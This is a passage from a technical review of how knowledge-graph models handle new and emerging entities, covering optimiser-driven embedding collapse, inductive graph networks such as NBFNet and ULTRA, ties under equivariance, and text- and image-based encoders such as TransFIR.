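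Adam upsets the balance because it gives each parameter its own step size. It divides a running average of the parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so parameters with small gradients get relatively large steps. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared gradient of a token's embedding is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore multiplies its gradients by a factor about 100 times as large. The updates to the embeddings no longer cancel, and the average embedding drifts away from the origin.

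Coupled Adam replaces the separate averages of the squared gradient with a single average over the vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared it with ordinary Adam in nine combinations of model and dataset size, with three runs of each. For a model with 125 million parameters, the isotropy of the embeddings under ordinary Adam was 0.31 after 5 billion training tokens, 0.21 after 10 billion and 0.10 after 20 billion. Under Coupled Adam it was 0.94, 0.91 and 0.83. After 20 billion tokens, the correlation between the embeddings' similarities and human judgements of word similarity was 0.57 with Coupled Adam, compared with 0.05 with ordinary Adam. Prediction improved much less, with a test loss of 2.97 instead of 3.03. Accuracy on standard language tasks hardly changed with the smallest dataset and improved slightly with the largest.

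The result about the average holds for the whole table, where the updates cancel, but the new entities' rows get only pushes, so their own average moves even under plain gradient descent. Adam makes this movement much faster. If the gradient on one position of a new entity's row stays at one millionth, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 moves that value by one billionth per update. Adam moves it by nearly 0.001, about a million times as far.

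Adam also changes how the rows come together. In the example with the candidate and Takata, the gap narrowed because one row was pushed seven times as hard as the other. If that ratio stayed constant, Adam would give both rows steps of equal length, and the gap would remain. But rows can also converge because they are pushed in different directions. Suppose two new entities are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and training alternates at random between questions with query vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each entity scores higher on the questions on its own side and is pushed away from them 7.4 times as hard as from the others, so both move towards the middle. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam would reduce the distance between them to about 1% of the original in 5,000 updates, however small their probabilities were. The push and the optimiser together cause this severe collapse without any weight decay,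 but the example is artificial. Real query vectors are less balanced, and if most of them pointed the same way, the two entities would mainly move in the same direction.

The difference between drifting and merging also limits what the language-model studies can show about graphs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite earlier work which found that the narrow cone comes from a shift of the average embedding, and that the embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic once the average is subtracted. The Collapse Ratio is calculated after subtracting the average, so embeddings could form an extremely narrow cone and still have a ratio of 1. Yu's and the Stollenwerks' experiments are strong evidence that training moves rarely used vectors, but weaker evidence that it removes the differences between them. Lazić and colleagues' finding that the vectors of never-used symbols become nearly the same matches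 LogCL more closely.

### Classes with few examples and classes with none

Work on image classifiers gives a more direct reason to expect merging. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens when some classes have many more training examples than others. A classifier's last layer has one vector for each class, just as LogCL has one for each entity. To simplify the mathematics, the researchers treated everything below the last layer as freely adjustable vectors, one per training example, and limited the average squared length of the vectors as a stand-in for weight decay.

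When all classes are the same size, the best solution places the class vectors at equal angles, as far apart as possible. Fang and colleagues considered two sizes of class, large and small. As the ratio between the sizes increases, the vectors of the small classes move closer together, and above a certain threshold they become identical. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. Because the threshold is finite, minority collapse can happen to classes that have plenty of examples.

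They tested the prediction on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Seven classes had 5,000 images each and the other three had fewer. As the imbalance grew, the vectors of the three small classes became parallel in a real network at almost exactly the ratio the theory predicted, under both weight-decay settings they tried.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover an entity with no training facts, although such an entity looks like the extreme case of a small class. The imbalance ratio is the size of a large class divided by the size of a small one, so it is undefined when the small class has no examples. For classes with no examples, a simpler argument gives a stronger result that doesn't depend on a threshold.

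If two entities are never the answer, their vectors appear in the loss only through the sum inside the logarithm, so swapping them doesn't change the loss. With the query vectors and all other entities held fixed, the loss is also convex in the two vectors, so the loss at the midpoint of two settings is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings. The midpoint between the original and swapped settings gives both entities the average of their two vectors, so replacing both vectors with their average never increases the loss. It also reduces their total squared length, which weight decay penalises, unless the vectors were already equal. So in any model that trains its output vectors separately with this kind of penalty, the best solution gives every never-answered entity exactly the same vector.

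The argument describes the end point of training, and real models may stop well short of it. It also doesn't apply directly to LogCL, whose output vectors come from shared layers. Without weight decay, merging two entities' vectors still doesn't raise the training objective, but it no longer lowers it. Even so, the argument means that two entities that are never the answer are interchangeable given the training data, and nothing in the loss favors keeping them apart, so their collapse isn't a defect of the training procedure.

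Freezing the new entities' rows or changing the optimiser could keep the entities distinguishable, but only by preserving random differences between them. Evidence that training removes these differences would not show that removing them makes the predictions worse.

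## The view that models should not store anything about particular entities

One way to avoid giving a new entity a row of random numbers is to have no entity rows at all. Several models learn only how relations combine and keep no parameters for France, Canada or any other entity. They apply the same parameters to a presidential candidate who appeared this morning as to a government that has been in the graph for years.

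### Rules that name no one

In *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2019) use a basketball example to argue for this view. An embedding for LeBron James can encode that he belongs to the Lakers and therefore probably lives in Los Angeles, but it contains nothing about players in other graphs. The rule "if X is married to Y and Y lives in Z, then X lives in Z" does not refer to any particular entity, so a model that learned it from data about the Lakers could use it to predict that Stephen Curry lives in California, even if neither Curry nor California was in the training graph.

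The six-entity graph has a pattern of the same kind: if X negotiates with Y, and Y negotiates with Z, then X will negotiate with Z. France negotiated with Germany on 3 March and Germany with Canada on 5 March, so the pattern correctly gives Canada as the answer to (France, negotiates with, ?, 20 March). In a graph of East African diplomacy, the same pattern could predict that Kenya will negotiate with Tanzania if Kenya has negotiated with Uganda and Uganda with Tanzania.

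Such patterns are only tendencies. Negotiation is mutual, so this one also predicts that Germany will negotiate with the Government of Mexico, because both have negotiated with Canada. A model has to learn how often each pattern holds, but it can learn that from any entities. Each training fact therefore improves the model's predictions about all entities, whereas in a lookup table it mainly improves the rows for the two entities involved.

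### Labels for position and signals from the question

Teru and colleagues' model, GraIL, scores one possible fact at a time. For (France, negotiates with, Canada), it first extracts the part of the graph that lies on short paths between the two countries. Only one path of up to three links joins them, so the extracted part contains France, Germany and Canada.

GraIL then labels each entity with its distances from the two ends. Germany is one link from each, so its label is (1, 1), while France and Canada get the fixed labels (0, 1) and (1, 0). These labels replace embeddings. A graph neural network takes them as input, passes messages along the links with a separate matrix for each relation, and computes a score from the result. If Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania were linked in the same way, the network would receive the same numbers and give the same score.

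Teru and colleagues prove that for any rule that follows a path, some setting of GraIL's parameters makes the score non-zero only when the rule's conditions hold. GraIL can therefore represent any such rule, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right setting. The labels matter in practice. When the researchers gave every entity the label (1, 1), a measure of how well the scores separate true facts from false ones fell from 91.68 to 82.07 on a graph drawn from Freebase.

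GraIL is slow because it has to extract a separate subgraph for each candidate answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* that GraIL would need about a month to answer the test questions of FB15k-237, a standard subset of Freebase. Their model, NBFNet, took four minutes.

NBFNet scores all the candidates in one pass by spreading a signal from the entity in the question. Every other entity starts at zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that the signal is a single number that starts at 1 in France. Each link multiplies it by a weight, in either direction: 0.8 for "negotiates with", 0.3 for "visits" and 0.1 for "makes a statement to". Ignoring signals that double back, the first step brings 0.8 to Germany and 0.3 to the Prime Minister of Romania. The second brings 0.64 to Canada and 0.03 to the Government of Romania, and the third brings 0.512 to the Government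 of Mexico. Germany has the strongest signal after France, but the usual protocol removes it because it is another true answer, which leaves Canada ahead of the rest.

The real network uses vectors of 32 numbers instead of single numbers, and its weights depend on the relation in the question. It adds up the signals from every route of up to six links. Raising the limit from two links to six increased its MRR on FB15k-237 from 0.345 to 0.415, while a limit of eight gave 0.416.

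Zhu and colleagues also traced which paths contributed most to particular predictions. For the nationality of the comedian Oliver Hardy, the top path ran through R. Little, who had impersonated him and was American. People probably tend to impersonate their compatriots, so this path is evidence of Hardy's nationality, though not proof.

GraIL's standard test uses a graph with none of the training entities. These are the shares of questions for which each model ranked the right answer in the top ten:

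| Test graph | RuleN (mined rules) | GraIL | NBFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, version 1 | 0.498 | 0.642 | 0.834 |
| FB15k-237, version 2 | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.949 |
| FB15k-237, version 3 | 0.877 | 0.828 | 0.951 |
| FB15k-237, version 4 | 0.856 | 0.893 | 0.960 |
| WN18RR, version 1 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.905 |
| WN18RR, version 3 | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.893 |
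| WN18RR, version 4 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.890 |

WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The scores look very high partly because the test ranks the right answer against only 50 random wrong ones, so even random ordering would put the right answer in the top ten about 20% of the time. Galkin, Yuan and colleagues found in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) that this method overstates accuracy compared with ranking the answer against every entity in the graph. Some of the inductive benchmarks also contain shortcuts.

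NBFNet's results on known entities are better evidence for the view. Its MRR was 0.415 on FB15k-237 and 0.551 on WN18RR, while the best lookup-table models in the comparison scored 0.359 and 0.497. Daza, Cochez and Groth had found that text encoders could handle new entities but were less accurate on known ones. NBFNet showed no such loss of accuracy here, and it used 3 million parameters where the lookup-table model TransE used 30 million.

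GraIL's results are less favourable to the view. When Teru and colleagues added TransE's entity embeddings to GraIL's position labels, the measure of separation for known entities in WN18RR rose from 90.91 to 96.20, so the entity-specific vectors held useful information that GraIL lacked.

### New relations as well as new entities

GraIL and NBFNet keep parameters for each relation, so neither can handle a graph whose relations are also new. *InGram* (Lee, Chung and Whang, 2023) solves this by building a second graph whose nodes are relations. It links two relations if they share entities, and more strongly if they share them often.

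In the six-entity graph, the Prime Minister of Romania makes one statement and one visit. He adds 1 × 1 ÷ 2² = 0.25 to the strength of the link between the two relations, which is the product of those counts divided by the square of his total. During training, InGram learns only how to combine neighbours. It computes a vector for each relation from the relation's neighbours in this second graph, and then a vector for each entity from the entity's neighbours and relations.

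Galkin and colleagues' model, ULTRA, also builds a graph of relations, but uses four types of link, depending on whether the entity that two relations share comes first or second in each fact. The Prime Minister of Romania comes first in both a statement and a visit, which makes a "head-to-head" link. France comes second in a visit and first in a negotiation, which makes a "tail-to-head" link. Germany comes second in one negotiation and first in another, so "negotiates with" has a tail-to-head link to itself.

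ULTRA runs NBFNet twice for each question, first on the graph of relations and then on the original graph. The first run starts at the relation in the question and produces a vector for every relation. The second run starts at the entity in the question and uses those vectors as the signal spreads. In a business graph, the relation "supplies" might also link to itself from tail to head, because a firm that buys parts often sells a product. If the rest of its surroundings in the graph of relations were similar too, ULTRA would treat chains of suppliers much as it treats chains of negotiations.

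Galkin and colleagues trained one ULTRA model with 177,000 parameters on three graphs and applied it to 54 others. In the zero-shot tests, the model got no training on the target graph. For 40 of those graphs, they could compare its MRR with the best published result from a model trained on the graph in question:

| Graphs | Best published model | ULTRA, zero-shot | ULTRA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
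| 27 with new entities, and in some cases new relations | 0.342 | 0.435 | 0.443 |
| 13 on which the published models knew every entity | 0.348 | 0.312 | 0.379 |
| All 40 | 0.344 | 0.395 | 0.422 |

Part of this small model's lead on graphs it has never seen comes from a better architecture rather than from transfer. When Galkin and colleagues trained a fresh copy of ULTRA on each of the 54 graphs, the average score was 0.393, compared with 0.366 for the zero-shot model. The zero-shot model did better than the fresh copies on the 18 graphs where only the entities were new (0.431 against 0.402) and worse on the 23 where the relations were new as well (0.345 against 0.392). Training it on more than three graphs brought little further improvement.

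Later designs are meant to distinguish more patterns. TRIX (2025) updates relation and entity vectors together, layer by layer, whereas ULTRA finishes updating the relation vectors first. Flock (2026) learns from random walks over the graph.

ULTRA multiplies vectors position by position, as DistMult does. *Geometric Structural Knowledge Graph Foundation Model* (Xin, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAMMA, which changes this multiplication. It runs two versions of the message passing in parallel, one using complex numbers and the other using split-complex numbers, whose imaginary unit squares to +1 instead of −1. GAMMA then weights the two versions separately for each candidate.

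Over 53 graphs, GAMMA had a zero-shot MRR of 0.376, compared with 0.360 for ULTRA. Its gain was largest where only the entities were new (0.441 against 0.412), and the two models tied on transductive graphs (0.310). The geometry seems to matter less than the paper's title suggests, because an ULTRA model with two identical branches and the same weighting scheme reached 0.372. The different number systems therefore account for only about a quarter of the gain. Xin and colleagues also chose which saved version of GAMMA to test by its average score on validation facts from the 53 target graphs, so the test was not fully independent of those graphs.

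### Transfer between temporal graphs

None of these models uses dates. *FITTER* (Pan, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) adds them to ULTRA. A vector learned for 5 March 2014 is no use on a graph about 1850, so FITTER numbers the time steps in order and encodes each number with fixed sine and cosine waves. It passes messages over the whole graph and, separately, over a window around the question's date, then combines the results.

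After training on ICEWS14, FITTER had an MRR of 0.429 on ICEWS05-15, compared with 0.327 for TRIX, 0.301 for ULTRA and 0.063 for InGram. However, these two datasets are closely related, since both come from ICEWS and cover 2014. On GDELT, FITTER scored 0.261 and TRIX 0.172. On YAGO, a graph of encyclopaedic facts with yearly dates, FITTER scored 0.792, but over 90% of the test questions repeat one from the previous year.

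On known entities, the lookup tables did better this time. Pan and colleagues trained FITTER on each graph and compared it with two temporal models that have a row for every entity, TComplEx and TNTComplEx. The questions asked for missing facts within the period that the data cover, rather than for future ones:

| Dataset | Better of the two lookup-table models | FITTER |
|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 0.619 | 0.583 |
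| ICEWS05-15 | 0.666 | 0.590 |
| GDELT | 0.346 | 0.245 |

The gap is largest on GDELT, which has by far the most facts per entity and so provides the most data for training a lookup table. NBFNet's advantage over lookup tables on static graphs therefore doesn't extend to temporal graphs, at least with these models.

In *GRATE*, Pan, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) measure time from the question's date instead. For a question about 20 March, the negotiation between Germany and Canada on 5 March is 15 days old. GRATE pairs up the numbers in each message and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the age of the fact. It then multiplies the message by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the rotated message matches the question, so an old fact can still count if it is relevant. Neither step adds learned parameters.

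Pan and colleagues added GRATE to ULTRA and TRIX, trained each combination on ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15, and tested it on 16 benchmarks made from GDELT and Wikidata. GRATE raised the average MRR of TRIX from 0.537 to 0.634 and that of ULTRA from 0.542 to 0.570, while FITTER scored 0.575. GRATE didn't improve TRIX on ICEWS18, where TRIX scored 0.274 without it and 0.273 with it.

In all these transfer tests, the model receives a set of observed facts about the target graph before it answers any questions. FITTER receives the target's whole training split, and Lee and colleagues require every test entity to appear in the observed facts. The entities are new to the model but, unlike emerging entities, already have facts in the graph.

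### Why entities without facts are interchangeable

A model that ignores names is equivariant, which has an exact definition. Let s(G, h, r, t) be the score that the model gives to the fact (h, r, t) when it has the graph G to work with. Let π be any renaming of the entities, and let π(G) be the graph after the renaming. The model is equivariant if, for every renaming,

s(π(G), π(h), r, π(t)) = s(G, h, r, t)

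When entities are renamed, the scores are invariant and the entity vectors are equivariant, because the vectors change places along with the entities. GraIL satisfies this condition because distances in a graph don't depend on names. ULTRA satisfies it for renamed relations as well as renamed entities.

Now suppose that on 1 April the catalogue contains the Mexican candidate and Takata, and that the model has no facts about either and no names or other features. Let π swap the two and leave everyone else alone. No fact mentions either of them, so the swap changes nothing and π(G) = G. If the question is whom the Government of Mexico will criticise, the definition gives

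s(G, government, criticises, candidate) = s(π(G), π(government), criticises, π(candidate)) = s(G, government, criticises, Takata)

The two scores are equal, whatever the model's architecture or training. The same argument shows that the two entities' vectors are equal. An equivariant model therefore has a Collapse Ratio of exactly zero for such entities even before training. In LogCL, by contrast, new entities differed before training, and training removed almost all of the differences.

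The argument also covers some entities that do have facts. If two officials have each made a single statement to the Government of Mexico on the same day, swapping them still leaves the graph unchanged. Galkin and colleagues note that ordinary graph networks give the same features to two nodes in symmetrical positions like these. GraIL's labels and NBFNet's signal break the symmetry when the question is about one of the two officials, because they mark that official. They don't help when the question is which official the government will reply to.

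### What a tie costs

For a new answer entity, the tie puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose m interchangeable candidates, including the right answer, share first place and the program breaks the tie at random. The right answer is then equally likely to end up in each place from 1 to m, so its expected reciprocal rank is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) ÷ m = H_m/m

where H_m stands for the sum in brackets. This is 0.75 for two candidates, 0.29 for ten and 0.052 for a hundred. It is also the best case. If five known entities rank above a hundred tied newcomers, the expected value drops to 0.030.

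This measure is fair only if the program breaks the tie at random. With a hundred tied candidates, the score would be 1 if the program always put the right answer first and 0.01 if it always put that answer last.

GDELT has 785 newcomers in its test period. If the catalogue lists them all from the start, an equivariant model that uses only recorded facts has a ceiling of 0.009 on the first to appear. The ceiling rises as newcomers appear and leave the tied group, and it averages about 0.034 if they appear one at a time. INSPIRE scored 0.2176 on GDELT questions whose answer was a newcomer. This is far above the ceiling, so it must be using information other than the recorded facts, most likely the entities' labels.

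A new query entity is a milder problem. If the question is who the Mexican candidate will make a statement to, the possible answers are mostly known entities with different histories, so an equivariant model can tell them apart. But it can't give the Mexican candidate and a Kenyan one different rankings. If the right answers are the Government of Mexico and the Government of Kenya, the best single ranking puts one first and the other second. It scores 1 on one question and ½ on the other, an average of 0.75. In general, the best possible score depends on how well the relation and the date alone predict the answer.

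Some of the models fall well below that ceiling. GraIL looks for paths between the new entity and each candidate but finds none, so it gets the same subgraph every time, containing only the two entities. All the known candidates tie, and GraIL would do no better than a random ordering. In the single-number version of NBFNet, the signal can't leave the new entity, so every other entity stays at zero. A real network can do better if its layers add constant terms, because candidates with different neighbourhoods can then get different values even without a signal.

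### Random vectors, first facts and types

The proof assumes that nothing distinguishes the new entities. InGram avoids the exact tie by giving every entity a random starting vector, so the candidate and Takata get different scores. But the vectors come from the same distribution, so each entity is equally likely to score higher, and the expected reciprocal rank among m such candidates still can't exceed H_m/m. Random vectors can help a network distinguish entities that do have facts, for example by showing whether two paths lead to the same neighbour or to two similar ones, but this benefit isn't guaranteed. Galkin and colleagues tested an InGram-style network for the relations in a stripped-down ULTRA. Average MRR was 0.192 when the relations started from random vectors and 0.199 when they all started from the same vector.

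A stronger reply is that the problem is short-lived. Once the candidate has made a statement to the Government of Mexico, a path leads from the candidate through the government to Canada, and the model can use any pattern that fits it. Questions about first appearances are a small share of the total, so a model could be useful while failing on all of them. But every new entity starts without links, and the methods depend heavily on the links it gains later. *Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs using Path-based Neural Networks* (Zhang and Liu, 2023) predicts a relation from three paths between two entities. If there are fewer than three, it uses paths that lead outwards from each of the two, but an emerging entity has neither kind of path.

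The remaining reply is to give the model each entity's type, such as politician or company. This keeps to the spirit of the view because all entities of a type share the same parameters. In *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues (2026) group a graph's entities by type, run a graph network over the groups, and use each group's vector as the starting point for its members.

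They also propose a way to group entities without type labels, using a list of the relations in which each entity takes part. For the relations "negotiates with", "makes a statement to" and "visits", the first three numbers show whether the entity does each of these things, and the last three show whether it is on the receiving end. The Prime Minister of Romania, who makes a statement and a visit, is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and France, which negotiates and receives a visit, is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Every entity without facts is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so this method puts all such entities in one group and leaves them tied.

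Real type labels would help. If a hundred newcomers were split evenly among ten types, and the model always ranked the right type first, the ceiling would rise from 0.052 to 0.29. But a graph with no facts about Takata doesn't show that Takata is a company, so someone has to supply the label.

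## The view that new entities need information from outside the graph

Side information is anything about an entity that the graph's facts do not contain, such as its type label, name, description or image. The case for using it follows from the tie between the Mexican candidate and Takata, which only side information can break in favour of the right answer. Side information matters most when the new entity is the answer, because the relation and the date give some guidance when the new entity is in the question.

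*PAGR* (2026), a design for retrieving facts from a growing knowledge base, describes two ways to place a new entity. The system can encode the entity's description or, if there is none, use its links to other entities. Because an emerging entity has no links, the system can use only its description.

### Learning to read descriptions

Daza and colleagues replaced the lookup table with BERT, a 2018 language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text. BERT reads the first 32 tokens of an entity's description (64 on the largest dataset) and produces a vector, which a matrix reduces to 128 numbers. A scoring function such as TransE or DistMult then uses the reduced vector as the entity's embedding. Training compares each true fact with 64 corrupted ones and adjusts BERT, the matrix and the relation vectors. No parameter belongs to a single entity, so the trained encoder can compute an embedding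 for anything that has a description.

For the WordNet graph WN18RR and the Freebase graph FB15k-237, the researchers set aside 10% of the entities for testing and ranked each answer against all entities, old and new. On Wikidata5M, which has 4.6 million training entities, the only candidates were 7,475 new ones. These are the MRRs:

| Encoder | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | Wikidata5M |
|---|---|---|---|
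| Average of word vectors, ignoring word order | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.362 |
| BERT with TransE | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.478 |
| BERT with DistMult | 0.248 | 0.146 | 0.472 |
| BERT with SimplE, a relative of DistMult | 0.239 | 0.144 | 0.493 |

The Wikidata5M result is the best evidence here for this view. All 7,475 candidates are new, so a model with no descriptions of them and no facts about them would rank them all as tied. Its expected reciprocal rank would be about 0.0013, compared with 0.493 for the best encoder.

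Word order matters much less on FB15k-237 than on WN18RR. Daza and colleagues suggest that keywords are enough to identify most people, films and teams, while dictionary definitions can differ in subtle ways. They also found that halving the number of training entities in FB15k-237 lowered the MRR by only about 27%, and they attribute the encoder's relative robustness partly to pretraining.

The descriptions in FB15k-237 and Wikidata5M come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A company or politician that has just appeared in the news may not have an article yet, and an article written later could state the fact that the model is supposed to predict. These results therefore show what a model can do with a good description, which many emerging entities lack.

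### Images of new paintings

For some entities, a picture is more informative than a name. In *VL-KGE*, Efthymiou, Rudinac and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 217,000 artworks and 4,000 artists from the website WikiArt. The graph has 22 relations, such as who created a work, its style and where it is kept. Artworks have images, while artists, styles and places have only text.

Their model uses CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to give a picture and a matching text similar vectors. In the simplest version, a known entity's embedding is the average of a learned row and its CLIP vector. A new entity has no learned row, so its embedding comes from CLIP alone. The rest of the model is a standard scoring function such as DistMult. None of the artworks in the test appear in the training data:

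| Model | MRR |
|---|---|
| DistMult with the graph only | 0.157 |
| CLIP with no training on the graph | 0.237 |
| DistMult with separately trained image and text encoders | 0.461 |
| DistMult with CLIP | 0.577 |

The scores are higher than they would be with a full catalogue, because each question has only the candidates that suit its relation. With 20 styles, for instance, even a random ordering would score 0.18 on questions about style. But the large differences between the models show that the image and the graph training both matter.

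CLIP alone ranks candidates by how well the image's vector matches the vector of a sentence such as "This painting was created by artist X." This score measures resemblance, which often doesn't show whether a particular relation holds. When ranking candidates for who influenced Pablo Picasso, CLIP put Picasso himself first. For Rembrandt's *Flora* (1634), it ranked Northern Renaissance as the most likely style, while the combined model correctly ranked Baroque first.

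Efthymiou and colleagues also tried adjusting CLIP during training. With ComplEx as the scoring function, adjusting the image encoder lowered the MRR on validation questions from 0.577 to 0.566, and adjusting the text encoder made almost no difference. CLIP's general knowledge from pretraining was apparently more useful than a closer fit to the training paintings.

### Language models and withheld entities

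A large language model can read an entity's description and may also have learned about the entity from its training text. Xue, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *RADAR* that the usual way of adapting such models to graphs wastes this advantage. A model trained to write out a graph's facts as sentences can do well by learning which names and relations tend to occur together, but these associations don't help with a name that wasn't in those facts.

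RADAR turns each fact into a multiple-choice question with four options, any number of which may be correct. Its language model, LLaMA, first learns from worked explanations, then trains by reinforcement learning on the questions it got wrong, with a reward that gives partial credit. To judge a new fact, RADAR uses the vector from one of LLaMA's middle layers rather than a written answer. A small classifier takes this vector and outputs the probability that the fact is true.

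To test how models handle new entities, Xue and colleagues withheld up to 40% of the entities in WN18RR and removed every training fact that involved them. RADAR was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at every level, especially on facts about withheld entities. With 40% withheld, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on those facts fell sharply, while RADAR's was much more stable. Access to a language model is therefore not enough, because the training also has to make the model use what the text means. However, RADAR trains on questions that include long descriptions of the entities, while ordinary fine-tuning uses short statements of facts, so the extra text may explain some of the difference.

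The task was also much easier than ranking every entity in the graph, because the model only had to label single facts as true or false, and half of them were true. With no entities withheld, RADAR was right 95.3% of the time on WN18RR, compared with 92.5% for ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of classifier. If it accepted false facts at its overall error rate of 4.7%, it would accept about 1,900 wrong answers when testing all 40,943 of the graph's entities as answers to one question.

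Xue and colleagues also report ranking results for other graphs, including an MRR of 0.415 on a version of FB15k-237. For these results, a lookup-table model called TuckER first picks the 15 most plausible candidates, and RADAR only reorders them. TuckER has no useful row for a new entity, so this setup would have the same problem with new entities as other lookup-table models.

### How TransFIR places a newcomer

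Daza's encoder and VL-KGE compute a new entity's vector from its own description or image. TransFIR, the model of Zhao and colleagues, also uses the new entity's name to find similar known entities, and then uses their recent histories. The idea is that if newly elected presidents tend to make a visit and then negotiate, the same pattern should apply to a president who has just appeared in the graph.

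The method starts by giving each entity e a vector h_e, which BERT computes from the entity's name. These vectors stay frozen. TransFIR then compares h_e with K learned cluster centres, c₁ to c_K, and assigns the entity to the nearest:

π(e) = the k for which ‖h_e − c_k‖² is smallest

Here ‖h_e − c_k‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors. Zhao and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 100, and 50 worked best on most datasets.

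Suppose the name "Presidential Candidate (Mexico)" has the vector (1, 2), and the two nearest cluster centres are (1.5, 1.5) and (−1, 1). The squared distances are 0.5 and 5, so the candidate can be assigned to the first cluster without any facts about the candidate. In the real model, that cluster also contains the Prime Minister of Romania and "Officials (Mexico)".

TransFIR next encodes the history of the entity in each question. It collects the entity's facts from a recent period and keeps those whose relations are most similar to the relation in the question. Keeping 30 facts worked best on most datasets. The model sorts these facts by date into a sequence that Zhao and colleagues call an interaction chain, and turns each one into a vector that combines the fact's two entities, relation and age. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, processes the sequence. The model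 then computes a weighted sum of the results, giving larger weights to facts that are more relevant to the question.

On 1 April the candidate's chain is empty, so the weighted sum, read literally, has no terms and equals the zero vector. The candidate's own history contributes nothing, and any useful information has to come from the rest of the cluster.

TransFIR provides this by averaging the chain vectors within each cluster at each time step. According to the paper's step-by-step listing, the average covers the entities that are in questions at that time. If the Prime Minister of Romania's chain vector is (0.8, 0.2) and that of the Mexican officials is (0.4, 0.6), their average is (0.6, 0.4). The model adds a multiple of this average, which the paper calls c^dyn, to the entity's text vector:

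new vector = h_e + ω_e × c^dyn

A small network computes the multiplier ω_e from h_e and the average. If ω_e is 0.5, the candidate's vector becomes (1, 2) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) = (1.3, 2.2). A scoring function then compares it with the vectors of all possible answers, which have been updated the same way.

The equations leave some cases unclear, such as whether the candidate's empty chain counts as a zero vector in the average. If it does, the average shrinks to (0.4, 0.27). If no other member of the cluster appears in a question that day, the candidate has nothing to borrow and its vector remains (1, 2). The result for one question therefore depends partly on which other questions the model receives for the same date.

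The paper is also inconsistent about which entities receive the transfer. The main equations and the listing apply it to every entity, but the appendix says that in practice it applies only to entities that are not the subject of a question at that time. Under that rule, when the question is about the candidate, the candidate would get no borrowed pattern, and only the possible answers would.

### What moves the cluster centres

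Zhao and colleagues describe the clusters as "interaction-aware", meaning that they reflect how entities behave as well as what they are called. The published equations don't support this. They train the centres with two terms, in which sg[ ] marks a value that the program treats as a constant:

codebook loss = ‖sg[h_e] − c‖²

commitment loss = ‖h_e − sg[c]‖²

Both terms equal the squared distance between an entity's vector and its centre, but they have different gradients. The gradient of the codebook loss with respect to the centre is 2(c − h_e). In the example, this is 2 × (0.5, −0.5) = (1, −1), so with a learning rate of 0.1 the centre moves from (1.5, 1.5) to (1.4, 1.6), closer to the candidate.

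The commitment loss has a gradient only on h_e, which it would pull towards the centre. This makes sense when a trainable encoder produces the vectors, but TransFIR's vectors are frozen. The commitment loss therefore adds to the total loss without affecting any parameter, whatever its weight.

The link-prediction loss doesn't move the centres either. Once TransFIR has assigned an entity to a cluster, it uses only the cluster's number. The centre c_k doesn't enter the score, and the choice of the nearest centre has no useful gradient. By these equations, the centres depend only on the names, and training them is a form of k-means clustering, which moves each centre towards the average of its members. The released code may do something more, but in the published method, a new entity's name alone determines which entities' histories TransFIR uses for it.

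### The Mexican candidate's statement

TransFIR correctly predicted that the recipient of the candidate's statement would be the Government of Mexico. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the candidate's cluster. The Prime Minister of Romania had made statements to the Government of Romania, and Mexican officials had made statements to the Government of Mexico.

These patterns explain why the answer should be a government, and probably the speaker's own, but they don't fully explain why it should be Mexico's. A Kenyan presidential candidate in the same cluster would receive the same cluster average. The information that this candidate is Mexican has to come from the text vector h_e, which BERT computed from a name containing the word "Mexico". The answer's name contains the same word, so the model could be succeeding partly by matching names that mention the same country.

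One could test this by removing "(Mexico)" from the candidate's name and running the query again. If TransFIR then ranked several governments about equally, the type of answer would be coming from the borrowed pattern and the country from the name. Both are legitimate evidence, but only the borrowed pattern requires the interaction chains.

### Removing parts and changing the encoder

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter by removing or replacing them one at a time. One version had no interaction chains, one used static clusters instead of learned ones, one had no transfer within clusters, and one used random vectors instead of BERT's. Accuracy generally fell in every case. Replacing the learned clusters or dropping the transfer usually caused the largest fall in the share of questions with the right answer in the top ten. Replacing the learned clusters reduced MRR the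 most.

This result is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the view. If a new entity's name were the only useful source of information, replacing the text vectors with random ones should have lowered scores the most, because it would also assign new entities to arbitrary clusters. One explanation is that the scores average over both directions of each fact. When the new entity is in the query, the relation and the histories of known candidates still help, even if the new entity's vector is meaningless. Separate results for new query entities and new answer entities would test this explanation.

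The effect of the learned clusters is also hard to explain if they are only a form of k-means. Either the static clusters were a poor substitute for some other reason, or the code trains the centres in a way the equations don't show.

Zhao and colleagues also compared four text encoders. The figures are the share of emerging questions with the right answer in the top ten:

| Text encoder | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | GDELT |
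|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 32.5% | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| T5 | 30.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| RoBERTa | 29.3% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 25.7% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| Best earlier model | 22.7% | 18.0% | 11.3% |

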